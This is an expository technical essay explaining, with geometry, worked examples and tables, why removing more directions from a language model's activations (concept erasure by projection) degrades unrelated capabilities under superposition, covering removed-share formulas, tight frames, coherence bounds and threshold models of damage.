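# Why removing more directions from a model's activations harms unrelated capabilities

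## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Researchers can therefore remove a concept without retraining the model by finding the directions that represent it and deleting them from the vectors while the model runs. This can also harm abilities that seem unrelated to the concept, and deleting more directions tends to do more harm. The usual explanation is that models store more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, so the directions have to overlap a little, and removing any part of the space removes some of the information about many concepts.

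### The residual stream and its features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and carries one vector for each token from layer to layer. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as the running vector that the layers read from and write to. Each layer writes by adding an update, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vector for the token and its position plus the sum of all earlier updates. *Subspace Networks* (2025) gives the full expansion. The vector's width, d, is its number of entries, often a few thousand.

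An edit to the stream therefore reaches every later component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that a search of one transformer's stream after layer 8 found no directions that all later components fail to read. The query matrices of the attention heads in the next three layers together spanned the entire stream. This result doesn't show how much depends on each direction, because a direction counts as read even if only one head reads it, with a tiny weight.

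A feature is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction, such as "this text is in French" or "the subject is plural". In the picture that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, work with, an activation h is a weighted sum of feature directions:

h = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃ + …

Each f is a direction, taken here to have length one, and each x is how strongly that feature is present, which is usually zero. The dot product of h with f₁ gives a reading of feature 1. Levine's example is the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table …". A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on activations, may be able to classify the subject as plural from the vector at the last word, and adding a suitable vector there may make "are" more likely than "is".

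Some concepts take up more than one direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites work that found the days of the week and the months laid out in circles, each taking up two dimensions. So someone removing a concept may have good reason to remove several directions.

### Superposition

A space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually orthogonal directions. To see what a network does when it has more features than dimensions, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, with a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero) at the end. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other three.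 When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is zero when they are orthogonal. Overlap causes interference, which is the error that other active features add to the readout of a given feature.

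Three features in a plane are enough to show it. Put their directions at 120 degrees to one another:

- f₁ = (1, 0)
- f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Every pair of vectors has an overlap of −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the reconstruction is exact, even though three features share two dimensions. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its true strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel to zero, and Shi and colleagues point out for this same arrangement that no decoder can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active. The scheme works only because features are sparse, meaning that most are absent most of the time, so they are rarely active together.

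It is still uncertain how far this carries over to real language models, and Elhage and colleagues themselves called it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. The best direct measurement is in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), which covers four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the model's output head, the final matrix that turns activations into token scores. Vocabularies run to more than fifty thousand tokens, while activations have at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions must overlap. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, which is about what near-orthogonal packing predicts. But Shi and colleagues note that this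 analysis did not measure intermediate layers, which is where most removals take place. Successful probes can't establish overlap in those layers either, because they show only that a concept has a direction, which would be equally true if all the directions were orthogonal.

### Why wide spaces have room

Overlaps can be tiny in thousands of dimensions, unlike the severe overlap of −1/2 in the plane. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random directions lies along axis one, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the second direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to one, and no axis is special, so each squared coordinate averages 1/d. The typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size, the scaling that *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also gives for randomly chosen feature directions. At a width of 4,096, this is 1/64, or about 0.016, which puts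 the two directions within one degree of a right angle.

The number of directions that fit with pairwise overlaps of at most some small fixed ε grows exponentially with the width. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which Levine and Elhage et al. both cite. However, the Welch bound shows that with n features in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any pair must be at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). For a million features at width 4,096, this again comes to about 1/64, so no arrangement can make every pair overlap much less than random directions typically do.

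The small overlaps also add up. A related bound in the survey by Shi and colleagues implies that the squared overlaps between one feature and all the others must sum, on average, to at least n/d − 1. For the million features, that sum is about 243, while a feature's squared overlap with itself is 1. The interference stays manageable because features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. If a hundred other features are active at strength 1 and their errors have random signs, the total interference is about √100 × 1/64, or 0.16, which a threshold can mostly filter out. A feature in superposition thus depends on the margin between its signal and the background noise, and anything that weakens the signal reduces that margin.

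### Deleting a subspace and adding a vector

Projecting out means subtracting from an activation its component inside a chosen subspace. Let the subspace have rank k, meaning that k linearly independent directions span it, and let u₁, …, u_k be orthogonal unit vectors spanning the same subspace. The edited activation is

h′ = h − α[(u₁·h)u₁ + … + (u_k·h)u_k]

where the strength α is the fraction that gets subtracted. At α = 1 nothing remains along the chosen directions. Any two activations that differed only inside the subspace become identical, and no later layer can tell them apart from that vector alone.

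People easily confuse removing directions with steering, the other common edit. Steering adds one fixed vector v to every activation, so h′ = h + v. Every activation moves by the same amount, so the differences between activations don't change.

In the triangle, projecting out f₁, the horizontal axis, removes feature 1 but also removes the horizontal part of feature 2. Feature 2 shrinks to (0, 0.87), which has three quarters of its former squared length. The reading along its original direction was 1 when the feature was present and 0 when it was absent, and is now 0.75 and 0. Subtracting f₁ from every activation instead would make the readings 1.5 and 0.5. The gap would still be 1, so a later layer could restore the old values with a constant correction. Projecting out one more direction would leave nothing of any feature, because the space has only two dimensions.

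Steering can still do harm. Shi and colleagues review a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which stronger steering steadily reduced instruction following for every method tested. A constant shift by itself erases no distinctions, so the harm must come from pushing activations outside their usual range.

### The claim in three steps

The argument that more removal means more unrelated harm goes like this:

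1. The features of a language model overlap, because there are more of them than dimensions.
2. A subspace removed in order to delete one concept therefore also contains a part of many other features.
3. Each further direction takes more from those features, and so costs unrelated tasks more.

The premise that features overlap is an empirical one about trained models, with the support and gaps described above. If features do overlap, it follows from geometry that removing a subspace also removes part of any feature that overlaps with it. Given the directions, we can calculate a feature's removed share, which is how much of it lies in the subspace, without observing the model's behavior. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) states without qualification that when features share dimensions, modifying one inevitably perturbs others.

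The same paper also supplies a reason for caution. It imagines a model with five features in three dimensions: rock, paper and scissors share a plane, while heads and tails share a line at right angles to it. Deleting the whole hand-game plane would cost the coin features nothing. Elhage and colleagues saw something similar in their trained toy networks, where features often settled into separate groups with no overlap between groups. More features than dimensions guarantees that some pair overlaps. It does not guarantee that the concept someone wants to delete overlaps with everything else, and if real models are organised in such groups, the harm from a well-aimed removal should stay local. (A badly aimed one is another matter. A random subspace will usually cut into every feature, even when all the features are orthogonal.)

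The last step is a claim about behaviour, and geometry supports only part of it. If the larger subspace contains the smaller one, the loss to each feature cannot shrink as k grows. Whether the model then performs worse depends on what later layers do with the weakened signal. A 5% loss might leave the output unchanged, or small losses in thousands of features might compound. The effect also depends on which directions are removed. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer of width 64 in which removing 2, 4 or 8 directions picked out by a probe barely changed accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions, the usual control for rank, cut it substantially. At high rank, both removals destroyed nearly all of the accuracy. The number of directions therefore clearly matters in that small model, but at low rank it does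 not fully explain the damage.

### What counts as collateral damage

Researchers measure the harm in three main ways, and the choice affects how large it looks. Task accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. It is easy to interpret but coarse, since a model can become much less certain of an answer without changing it. Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability the model gave to each token that came next. Dividing the total, in bits, by the number of bytes of text gives bits per byte, which researchers can use to compare models that split text into tokens differently. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the unedited model compares the whole output distributions before the edit (p) and after it (q), by summing p·log(p/q) over the possible next tokens. It is zero only if the distributions match, and researchers can compute it without knowing the correct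 answers.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2, and an edit changes these to 0.51 and 0.49. Accuracy stays the same because the right answer is still the more likely one. But cross-entropy on that answer triples, from 0.32 to 0.97 bits, and the KL divergence is about 0.26 bits. The KL divergence would also be above zero if the edit had improved the answer, so it measures how much the output changed, which is damage only if the original output was worth keeping.

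By any measure, a drop in performance is collateral damage only if the task does not depend on the removed concept. If someone removes grammatical number and the model starts writing "the keys is", the removal has worked. Some passages in general text will involve the concept, so a rise in average cross-entropy on that text mixes intended and unintended effects.

You also can't always tell from a task's description what a model uses to do it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) on a classifier that predicted people's professions from the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. In its training data, gender predicted the label perfectly. When Marks and colleagues switched off the internal features that a human annotator judged irrelevant to profession, accuracy on the group the classifier had served worst rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Switching off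 the same number of random features left it at 24.4%. Predicting profession shouldn't depend on gender, but this classifier relied on it heavily, so the task could not have been used to test whether removing gender harms unrelated capabilities.

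## How much of each feature a projection removes

The removed share of a feature depends only on the directions, so we can work it out on paper. Put the orthogonal unit vectors u₁, …, u_k that span the removed subspace side by side as the columns of a matrix U. For a feature direction f of length one, Uᵀf is the list of its dot products with those vectors, and the removed share s is the sum of their squares:

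s = ‖Uᵀf‖² = (u₁·f)² + … + (u_k·f)²

By Pythagoras, the part of f that survives has squared length 1 − s. Its dot product with the original f is also 1 − s, so the reading of an active feature along its own direction falls from 1 to 1 − s. In the triangle, projecting out f₁ gives s = (−1/2)² = 1/4 for feature 2, so its reading falls to 0.75. Everything below assumes complete removal, with strength α = 1.

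### Removing a random subspace

The squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/d, so k random perpendicular directions together take k/d from f on average.

To find the spread around that average, we can hold the subspace fixed and draw f at random, which gives the same distribution. We draw f by taking a vector of d independent standard normal numbers and dividing it by its length. The removed share is then the sum of k of the squared numbers divided by the sum of all d. *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (2026) proves that this ratio follows a beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (d − k)/2. Its variance is 2k(d − k)/(d²(d + 2)), which *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics* gives in an equivalent form.

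The table gives the mean share and, after the ±, the standard deviation in percentage points. The second width, 768, is the width of the smallest GPT-2 model.

| Directions removed (k) | Removed share at d = 4,096 | Removed share at d = 768 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024% ± 0.035 | 0.13% ± 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.24% ± 0.11 | 1.3% ± 0.58 |
| 100 | 2.4% ± 0.34 | 13% ± 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 24% ± 0.95 | impossible, since k exceeds d |

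Removing the same number of directions erases more than five times as much of each feature in the narrower model, so we can infer little about how much is erased from the rank unless we also know the model's width.

When k is 1, the standard deviation of the loss is larger than its mean. Half of all features lose less than 0.011%, while about one in a million loses more than 0.6%. The relative spread shrinks roughly as √(2/k), so removing a hundred random directions at width 4,096 takes between 1.8% and 3.1% from nearly every feature. Removing a large random subspace therefore shrinks all features by nearly the same proportion. This happens even when features are orthogonal, so damage from random removals is not in itself evidence of superposition.

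### The sum rule

Someone deleting a concept chooses directions related to it rather than random ones, so a result that holds for any subspace is useful. If the features are spread evenly over the space, such a result exists for the total amount removed across all features.

The coverage of a unit direction u is the sum of the squared dot products of u with n features of length one. In d-dimensional space, each feature contributes its squared length, 1, to the total coverage of d perpendicular axes, so the total is n and the average per axis is n/d. A tight frame is a set of vectors that covers every direction equally, so if the features form a tight frame, every direction has coverage exactly n/d, the constant that *Random Tight Frames* (2011) gives.

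Now remove any subspace of rank k. The removed share of a feature is its squared dot products with u₁, …, u_k, added up. Sum that over all the features and change the order of addition:

total removed share = coverage of u₁ + … + coverage of u_k = kn/d

This derivation holds for any subspace, so the average feature loses a fraction k/d whether the subspace was chosen carefully or at random.

The triangle is a tight frame with n = 3 and d = 2, so removing any single direction should cause a total loss of 3/2 across the three features. *Cross Frame Potential* (2022) works out the same constant for three unit vectors in the plane. If we remove f₁, the features lose 1, 1/4 and 1/4. If we remove the vertical axis instead, they lose 0, 3/4 and 3/4. The total is 3/2 in both cases, but the loss is distributed differently among the features.

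There is some reason to expect a model to end up near a tight frame. *Random Tight Frames* also records that the sum of the squared overlaps between all pairs of unit features, counting each feature with itself, is at least n²/d when n is at least d, and that only tight frames reach this minimum. For the triangle, the minimum is 9/2. Training that only reduced total interference would therefore push the features towards even coverage, but real training has other objectives too.

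In a model of width 4,096 with 4,096 orthogonal features, the features also form a tight frame, with a coverage of 1 in every direction. Deleting ten of them removes those ten completely and leaves the other 4,086 intact, so the total loss is 10. If the model instead stores a million features evenly in the same width, deleting ten orthogonal directions that are themselves features causes a total loss of 10 × 1,000,000/4,096, or about 2,441. The ten deleted features account for 10 of that. The other 2,431 is spread over the remaining 999,990 features, which lose 0.243% each on average.

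In both models, the projection removes an average of 10/4,096, or 0.244%, of each feature. Superposition therefore spreads the loss across more features without increasing the average. With orthogonal features, someone who finds exactly the right ten directions can remove them without affecting anything else, but superposition mostly rules this out.

### A limit on the loss to any one feature

The sum rule fixes the total loss but not how it is divided among features. To limit how much a single unrelated feature can lose, we need to know something about its overlaps with the directions we remove.

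Let g₁, …, g_k be the removed features, and let μ be the largest absolute dot product between any two features in the model. An unrelated feature f has dot products c₁, …, c_k with the removed features, each at most μ in absolute value. If the removed features were orthogonal to each other, f would lose c₁² + … + c_k² of its squared length, a loss of at most kμ².

They usually overlap, though, and then the plain sum of squares is wrong. The correct formula, which Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen (2014), in *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay*, use for a signal-processing problem with the same geometry, is

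s = cᵀG⁻¹c

where c is the list of dot products and G is the k × k table of overlaps among the removed features, with ones on the diagonal. The inverse of G can stretch c by at most one over G's smallest eigenvalue, so s is at most kμ² divided by that eigenvalue. Gershgorin's theorem puts every eigenvalue of G within (k − 1)μ of 1, because each row has a 1 on the diagonal and k − 1 other entries of size at most μ. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise* (2009) uses the same step. Provided that (k − 1)μ is below 1, it follows that

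s ≤ kμ² / (1 − (k − 1)μ)

At width 4,096, with μ = 1/64 and k = 10, the numerator is 10/4,096 and the denominator is 55/64, so no unrelated feature can lose more than 0.28%, slightly above the 0.24% average for a random subspace.

The bound gets much worse as k grows. Removing fifty features could remove up to 5.2% of an unrelated one, and at k = 64 the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer limits the loss. Removing a random subspace of rank 64 removes 1.6% on average. Herzet and colleagues show that the bound is exact when every pair of vectors has the same negative overlap, −μ. The triangle is an example with μ = 1/2 and k = 2, where the formula gives 1 and removing f₂ and f₃ does delete f₁ entirely. Overlaps of equal size and the same sign are unlikely among thousands of unrelated features, so I'd treat the formula as a guarantee for small k and not as a forecast for large k.

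Setting μ to 1/64 is also optimistic. That is about the Welch bound for a million features at this width, and reaching it requires every pair of features to overlap equally. Liu and colleagues note that this is possible only for up to d(d + 1)/2 features, about 8.4 million here. Random directions have a larger maximum overlap. A formula in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) guarantees with 99% probability that no two of a million random directions at width 4,096 overlap by more than about 1/8. With μ at 1/8, the bound on how much a projection removes is useless from k = 8 onwards.

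The bound is pessimistic mostly because it treats every overlap as if it were the worst one. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) describes the Babel function, an alternative to μ that gives the largest total overlap between one vector and a given number of others. Here, we can replace (k − 1)μ in the denominator with the largest total overlap between any one removed feature and the rest of the removed set, and use f's actual dot products with the removed features in the numerator. Someone who knows the directions doesn't need a bound, since ‖Uᵀf‖² gives the exact answer.

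### Why the remaining features interfere more

A projection shrinks both the signal of each remaining feature and the interference from other features. How well the signal can be told from the noise depends on the ratio between them.

Take two random features, f and g, and remove a random subspace of rank k. The reading of f when f is active falls from 1 to about (d − k)/d. The interference from g is the dot product between what survives of f and what survives of g. Both surviving parts lie in a space of d − k dimensions, each has a length of about √((d − k)/d), and they point in random directions there. By the usual rule for random directions, which also follows from a lemma in *High-Probability Guarantees for Random Zeroth-Order Gradient Descent on Smooth Functions* (2026), the typical cosine between the surviving parts is 1/√(d − k), up from 1/√d. Multiply this by the two lengths to get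 the interference, then divide by the surviving signal, and the lengths cancel:

interference relative to signal ≈ 1/√(d − k)

This is the typical overlap in a model of width d − k, so the edited model looks geometrically like a narrower one that stores the same features.

The effect is small at first. At width 4,096, removing 100 directions raises relative interference by 1.2%. Removing 1,000 raises it by 15%, which increases the total interference from a hundred active features in the earlier example from 0.16 of the signal to 0.18. At width 768, removing 100 directions raises relative interference by 7%.

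A similar result holds for any subspace if the features form a tight frame. *Euclidean ∨-systems and real PK arrangements* (2026) includes a short proof that projecting a tight frame onto a subspace gives a tight frame for that subspace. The remaining parts of the features therefore still cover every remaining direction equally, at n/d, but their squared lengths now average (d − k)/d instead of 1. If they all shrink equally and we scale them back to length one, the coverage becomes n/(d − k), exactly as in a model of width d − k. With a million features, removing 1,000 directions then raises the sum of one feature's squared overlaps with all the others from 243 to 322. If some features shrink more than others, the match is only approximate.

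In the triangle, projecting out f₁ leaves f₂ and f₃ pointing in opposite directions along a line. Elhage and colleagues found the same antipodal pair in their toy networks. A ReLU can still tell the two features apart as long as they are never active together, so the narrower model works, but it handles features that occur at the same time less well.

Garg and colleagues show that the number of dimensions needed to read features linearly to a fixed accuracy grows about as the square of the number of features active at once, but only as the logarithm of the number stored. If the same constants hold before and after the edit, removing 1,000 of 4,096 dimensions reduces by about 13% the number of features that can be active at once without losing that accuracy.

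Bounds proved by Herzet and colleagues imply that after k features are removed, the cosine between two surviving features is at most μ/(1 − kμ). With μ = 1/64, removing ten features can raise the cosine from 1/64 to at most 1/54. For random features, the typical overlap would barely change.

### Directions that nearly coincide

In these formulas, k is the number of dimensions that a projection deletes, which can differ from the number of directions that a researcher has estimated. For example, training twenty probes for closely related concepts may produce twenty slightly different versions of the same direction.

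*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes a case like this. It measures the effective rank of a set of probe directions, which is the smallest number of perpendicular components needed to account for a chosen fraction of their total squared length. In every layer except the second-to-last, the effective rank at a fraction of 95% was 1, meaning the probe directions lay almost along a single line.

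Whether such a set counts as one direction or many depends on how the researcher removes it. Consider two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.99:

- Projecting out their exact span deletes a plane, so k is 2. The small difference between the vectors, once rescaled to length one, becomes a full axis, and deleting it costs a random feature as much as deleting the shared direction does.
- Keeping only the main component and discarding the small one before projecting gives a k of 1.
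- Projecting out the first vector, and then the second from what is left, takes 2 − 0.99², or about 1.02, directions' worth from a random feature. The first step has already deleted nearly everything along the second vector.

(Subtracting both components of the original activation at once is simply a mistake, because it takes out the shared part twice.)

Nearly parallel directions count as fewer than k only if the procedure drops the small leftover components or removes the directions one at a time. An exact projection deletes every independent dimension, however little the estimated directions extend into it. If twenty probes differ mainly through estimation error, the nineteen leftover axes may have little to do with the concept, yet removing them may affect everything else as much as removing nineteen random directions. The overlap bound is uninformative here because nearly parallel directions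 overlap by almost 1, which makes (k − 1)μ close to 1 or larger.

### What the calculation assumes

Applying these results to a real language model takes more than the geometry. The assumptions that matter most are:

- The features spread evenly over the space.
- All features are equally important to the model's performance.
- Later layers read each feature linearly, along the direction that stores it.

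The assumption of even spread is the most doubtful. If coverage varies between a minimum A and a maximum B, a theorem in *Consequences of the Marcus/Spielman/Stivastava solution to the Kadison-Singer Problem* (2014) implies that removing k directions causes a total loss between kA and kB. In the five-feature model from *Spectral Superposition*, rock, paper and scissors give every direction in their plane a coverage of 3/2, while heads and tails give their line a coverage of 2. Removing the line causes a total loss of 2, more than the 1.67 that even spread predicts. Removing the plane causes a total loss of 3, less than the predicted 3.33.

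Even if features covered all directions equally, removing a few directions could damage some features much more than others. Suppose 4,096 dimensions split into 64 perpendicular blocks of 64 dimensions, with the same number of features spread evenly in each, so that the whole set is a tight frame. Deleting ten directions inside one block removes 15.6% of the average feature in that block and nothing from features in other blocks, yet the average over all features is still 0.244%. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues for roughly this structure, in which mutually exclusive features share a subspace and different groups occupy orthogonal subspaces.

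Other work suggests that related features lie close together because the overlap is useful to the model. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that alignment between features encodes how their meanings relate, based on a fairly small set of features with human ratings. In *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), the features of a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters overlapped most when training included no penalty for overlap. Adding the penalty left accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems about the same. At least in that model, training without the penalty had not made the features as orthogonal as they could be.

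When the subspace is random, every feature loses k/d on average, so the expected weighted average of the losses is also k/d, however important each feature is. Importance matters a great deal when the subspace is chosen, because most of what is removed might come from a few features that nearly every task uses, or from thousands that hardly any task uses. How much a feature loses may also depend on its frequency. In the toy networks that Liu and colleagues trained in strong superposition, the most frequent features were nearly orthogonal to each other, while rarer ones tended to have larger overlaps. A single value of μ doesn't capture that difference, and deleting one concept could remove more of rare features than of common ones.

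Linear reading combines two assumptions, one of which is that a later layer reads each feature along the direction that stores it. Garg and colleagues show that these directions can differ. Let a be the direction that stores a feature and b the one that a later layer uses to read it. A projection changes the reading by (Uᵀb)·(Uᵀa), which can be close to zero even if a loses most of its length. In one of their constructions, every storage direction contains the same large component, and every reading direction is nearly orthogonal to it. Deleting this component can remove 90% of every feature's squared length while hardly changing the readings. The example is extreme because it needs long vectors, and Garg and colleagues also prove that the two directions must coincide if both have length one and the readings are exact. Still, the share of squared length removed can, on its own, overstate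 what later layers lose.

The other is that the decoding is linear. With a suitable nonlinear decoder, the width needed grows only in proportion to the number of active features, instead of roughly as its square, so a model that decoded this way could lose more dimensions before its capabilities suffered. Garg and colleagues find that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear reading doesn't reduce the required width much. Any large reduction would have to come from more elaborate decoding, perhaps over several layers, and their results don't show whether trained transformers do this.

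## What the geometry predicts for performance as rank, strength and layer vary

The removed share describes what a projection does to directions. To predict performance from it, we have to assume how later layers respond to weakened features, and different assumptions give quite different curves. Some of what follows comes from published work, mainly a theorem about added vectors and two mathematical models of networks that compute in superposition. We derived the formulas for rank, partial removal and repeated removal from the geometry above, so they are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them.

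### Two predictions for rank

Both possibilities appear in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, who calculated how much loss interference between two features adds. In a network without a ReLU, the added loss is the squared overlap times the importance of the feature being interfered with, so even a tiny overlap adds some loss. In a network with a ReLU and a bias b, when one feature is active at full strength, the overlap plus b passes through the ReLU before being squared. If b is negative, overlaps no larger than its magnitude add no loss. For example, if b is −0.1 and the importance is 1, an overlap of 0.05 adds nothing, and an overlap of 0.2 adds 0.01 instead of 0.04.

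Suppose there is no such margin and performance changes smoothly with the displacement, which is the difference between the edited and original activations. The KL divergence from the unedited model is zero at zero displacement and never negative, so its slope there is zero, and for small displacements it grows with the square of their length. Removing a random k-dimensional subspace from a d-dimensional activation produces a displacement whose squared length is, on average, k/d of the activation's. Damage should therefore be proportional to k. At width 4,096, removing a hundred random directions should do ten times as much damage as removing ten.

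Cross-entropy has a nonzero slope at zero displacement because predictions of individual tokens are never perfect. Removing a random k-dimensional subspace from a d-dimensional activation h displaces it by −(k/d)h on average, so the slope's contribution to the change in loss also grows in proportion to k.

Damage grows in a straight line with the number of directions removed only if each direction adds about the same amount. That amount depends on how large the activations are along the direction and how sensitive the later layers are to it. Measured by KL divergence, these sensitivities can differ by a factor of about 70, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). Random subspaces average over such differences, but removing the most sensitive directions of a chosen subspace first should make the damage rise steeply and then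 level off.

Now suppose instead that later layers apply a threshold, treating a feature as present when its reading exceeds half of the full signal. If m features are active at strength 1, each interferes with the reading by about 1/√(d − k) of the signal. With random signs, these interferences add up to a roughly normal error with a standard deviation of √(m/(d − k)) times the signal. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, derives nearly the same quantity for a network that runs many small circuits at once. In that network, the mean squared error from overlap is about the number of neurons in the active circuits divided by the network's width.

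The table works this out for 40 active features at width 768.

| Directions removed | Dimensions left | Interference relative to signal | Error rate, threshold at half the weakened signal | Missed features, threshold unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 768 | 0.23 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 133 | 635 | 0.25 | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 264 | 504 | 0.28 | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| 585 | 183 | 0.47 | 14% | 52% |

The fourth column assumes that the threshold falls with the signal, which understates the harm. The model's thresholds are part of its weights, so editing the activations doesn't change them. Transformers do rescale the stream to a standard length before each block (an attention or feed-forward unit), which makes up for some of the shrinkage. A feature's signal then falls to √((d − k)/d) instead of (d − k)/d, while the interference returns to its original size. False alarms therefore stay at 1.4%, but the model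 misses active features much more often, as the last column shows.

If loss is smooth, harm should grow in a straight line, so removing 264 directions should do twice as much harm as removing 133, and removing 585 should do 4.4 times as much. In the fourth column, the added error is 2.7 times as large at 264 directions as at 133, and 14 times as large at 585. Telling the two accounts apart at moderate rank would take fairly precise measurements.

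The contrast is sharper when fewer features are active. With 10 active features instead of 40, the error rate at width 768 is 0.0006% before any removal, 0.02% after removing 264 directions and 1.6% after removing 585. Greater width also helps, because the error rate depends only on the number of active features and the number of dimensions left after removal, d − k. With 40 active features, a model of width 4,096 would reach the error rate that a model of width 768 has before any removal only after 3,328 dimensions were removed.

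The absolute rates are only illustrative. In a model with 100,000 features, 40 of them active at once, an error rate of 1.4% would produce about 1,400 false positives, and it's hard to see how such a model could work. A real model of width 768 must have fewer features active at once, stricter thresholds or some way of correcting errors.

### How much margin a model has

Under the threshold account, how many directions can be removed before damage begins depends on how close the model already is to its limits. *Circuits in Superposition 2* estimates that a layer of width d can store on the order of e^(d/8m) features if the network doesn't compute with them, where m is the number active at once. If we replace d with d − k, removing k directions multiplies this capacity by e^(−k/8m), whatever the width. With 40 active features, removing 100 directions reduces the capacity by 27%, even though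 at width 4,096 it removes only 2.4% of each feature. In a model already close to this limit, errors would begin with the first few directions removed.

The limit on computation is much lower than the limit on storage. According to the same post, the number of circuits that a network can run in superposition grows only as the square of its width. If a projection acts like a loss of width, removing 100 of 4,096 dimensions lowers this limit by only about 5%. A network that has reached its limit on computation would still have plenty of room for storage, which makes it more plausible that performance stays flat while the first directions are removed. But both limits leave out constant factors, and the construction has no residual stream, so we can't use them to predict the rank at which a particular model will fail.

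A probe might miss the damage a projection does to a feature. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a feature can be present in activations. A feature is separable if some linear boundary divides the cases where it is active from those where it isn't, even by a tiny margin. The stronger condition is that a single read-off vector recovers the feature's value to within a fixed error on every input. The paper shows that a layer can compute reliably with features that meet the stronger condition, but not always with features that are only separable. A projection could therefore leave a feature easy for a probe to classify but useless to the layers that need it.

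Benchmarks average over many features with different margins. If the margins vary widely, each extra direction removed pushes a few more features past their thresholds, so the total damage may rise steadily even though each feature fails abruptly. A linear rise in damage therefore wouldn't rule out thresholds, but a long initial stretch with almost no damage would be hard to reconcile with smooth loss.

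There is some evidence for margins in real models. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that gradually moved the activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's. The model's output barely changed over a wide region and then changed sharply at a boundary. Randomly initialised models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and with model size. If removing directions has a similar effect, small removals should change performance least in large, well-trained models.

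Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations at an early layer of six language models towards various directions, keeping the length fixed, and measured the change in the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect, but the effect grew quickly beyond a certain angle. They also rotated towards mixtures of two directions and fitted an exponent p to the angles at which the response crossed a set level. An exponent of 2 means a mixture reaches that level with the same size of rotation as either direction alone, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. A higher exponent means the mixture needs a larger rotation.

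In Gemma-2-9B, the exponent p averaged 2.03 for both random directions and principal components, and 2.42 for directions computed from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Because p describes how the response depends on direction, a value near 2 is not evidence that damage grows quadratically with size. The same fit allows the response to grow with size in any way, including staying flat over some range. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that the plateaus might reflect general robustness instead of a mechanism that corrects interference.

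If the result carries over from rotations to removals, the harm from a removal depends on how its displacement is spread across features. Removing a random subspace takes a little from every feature, while removing a concept subspace takes a lot from a few. With an exponent above 2, the concentrated displacement should do more harm than a diffuse one of the same length. If the exponent of about 2.3 reported as typical across models also held for a hundred features together, spreading a displacement evenly over them, rather than concentrating it in one, would halve the quantity that determines the response.

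### Partial removal

At strength α, removal moves the activations α times as far as full removal would, so the squared displacement is proportional to α². The component along each removed direction falls to 1 − α of its original value, so half strength removes half of the concept's signal. If loss is smooth, half strength should do only a quarter of the damage of full removal, so the first part of a removal should do the least damage per unit of signal removed.

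Measures of how removal changes a feature grow at different rates as strength α increases. For an unrelated feature with removed share s, the squared displacement is α²s, the reading along the feature's own direction falls by αs, and its squared length falls by (2α − α²)s. Half strength therefore causes 25% of the squared displacement, 50% of the drop in the reading and 75% of the loss in squared length that full strength causes.

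The α² rule also holds approximately for relative interference. After a random removal, the signal is 1 − αk/d, and the squared interference from one other feature averages (1 − (2α − α²)k/d)/d. Dividing the latter by the square of the former gives about

(1/d)(1 + α²k/d)

when k is much smaller than d. The added interference power is thus proportional to α². With a threshold, the added errors can shrink even more. In the example of 40 active features at width 768, removing 264 directions at half strength gives an error rate of 1.8%, compared with 3.8% at full strength and 1.4% without any removal.

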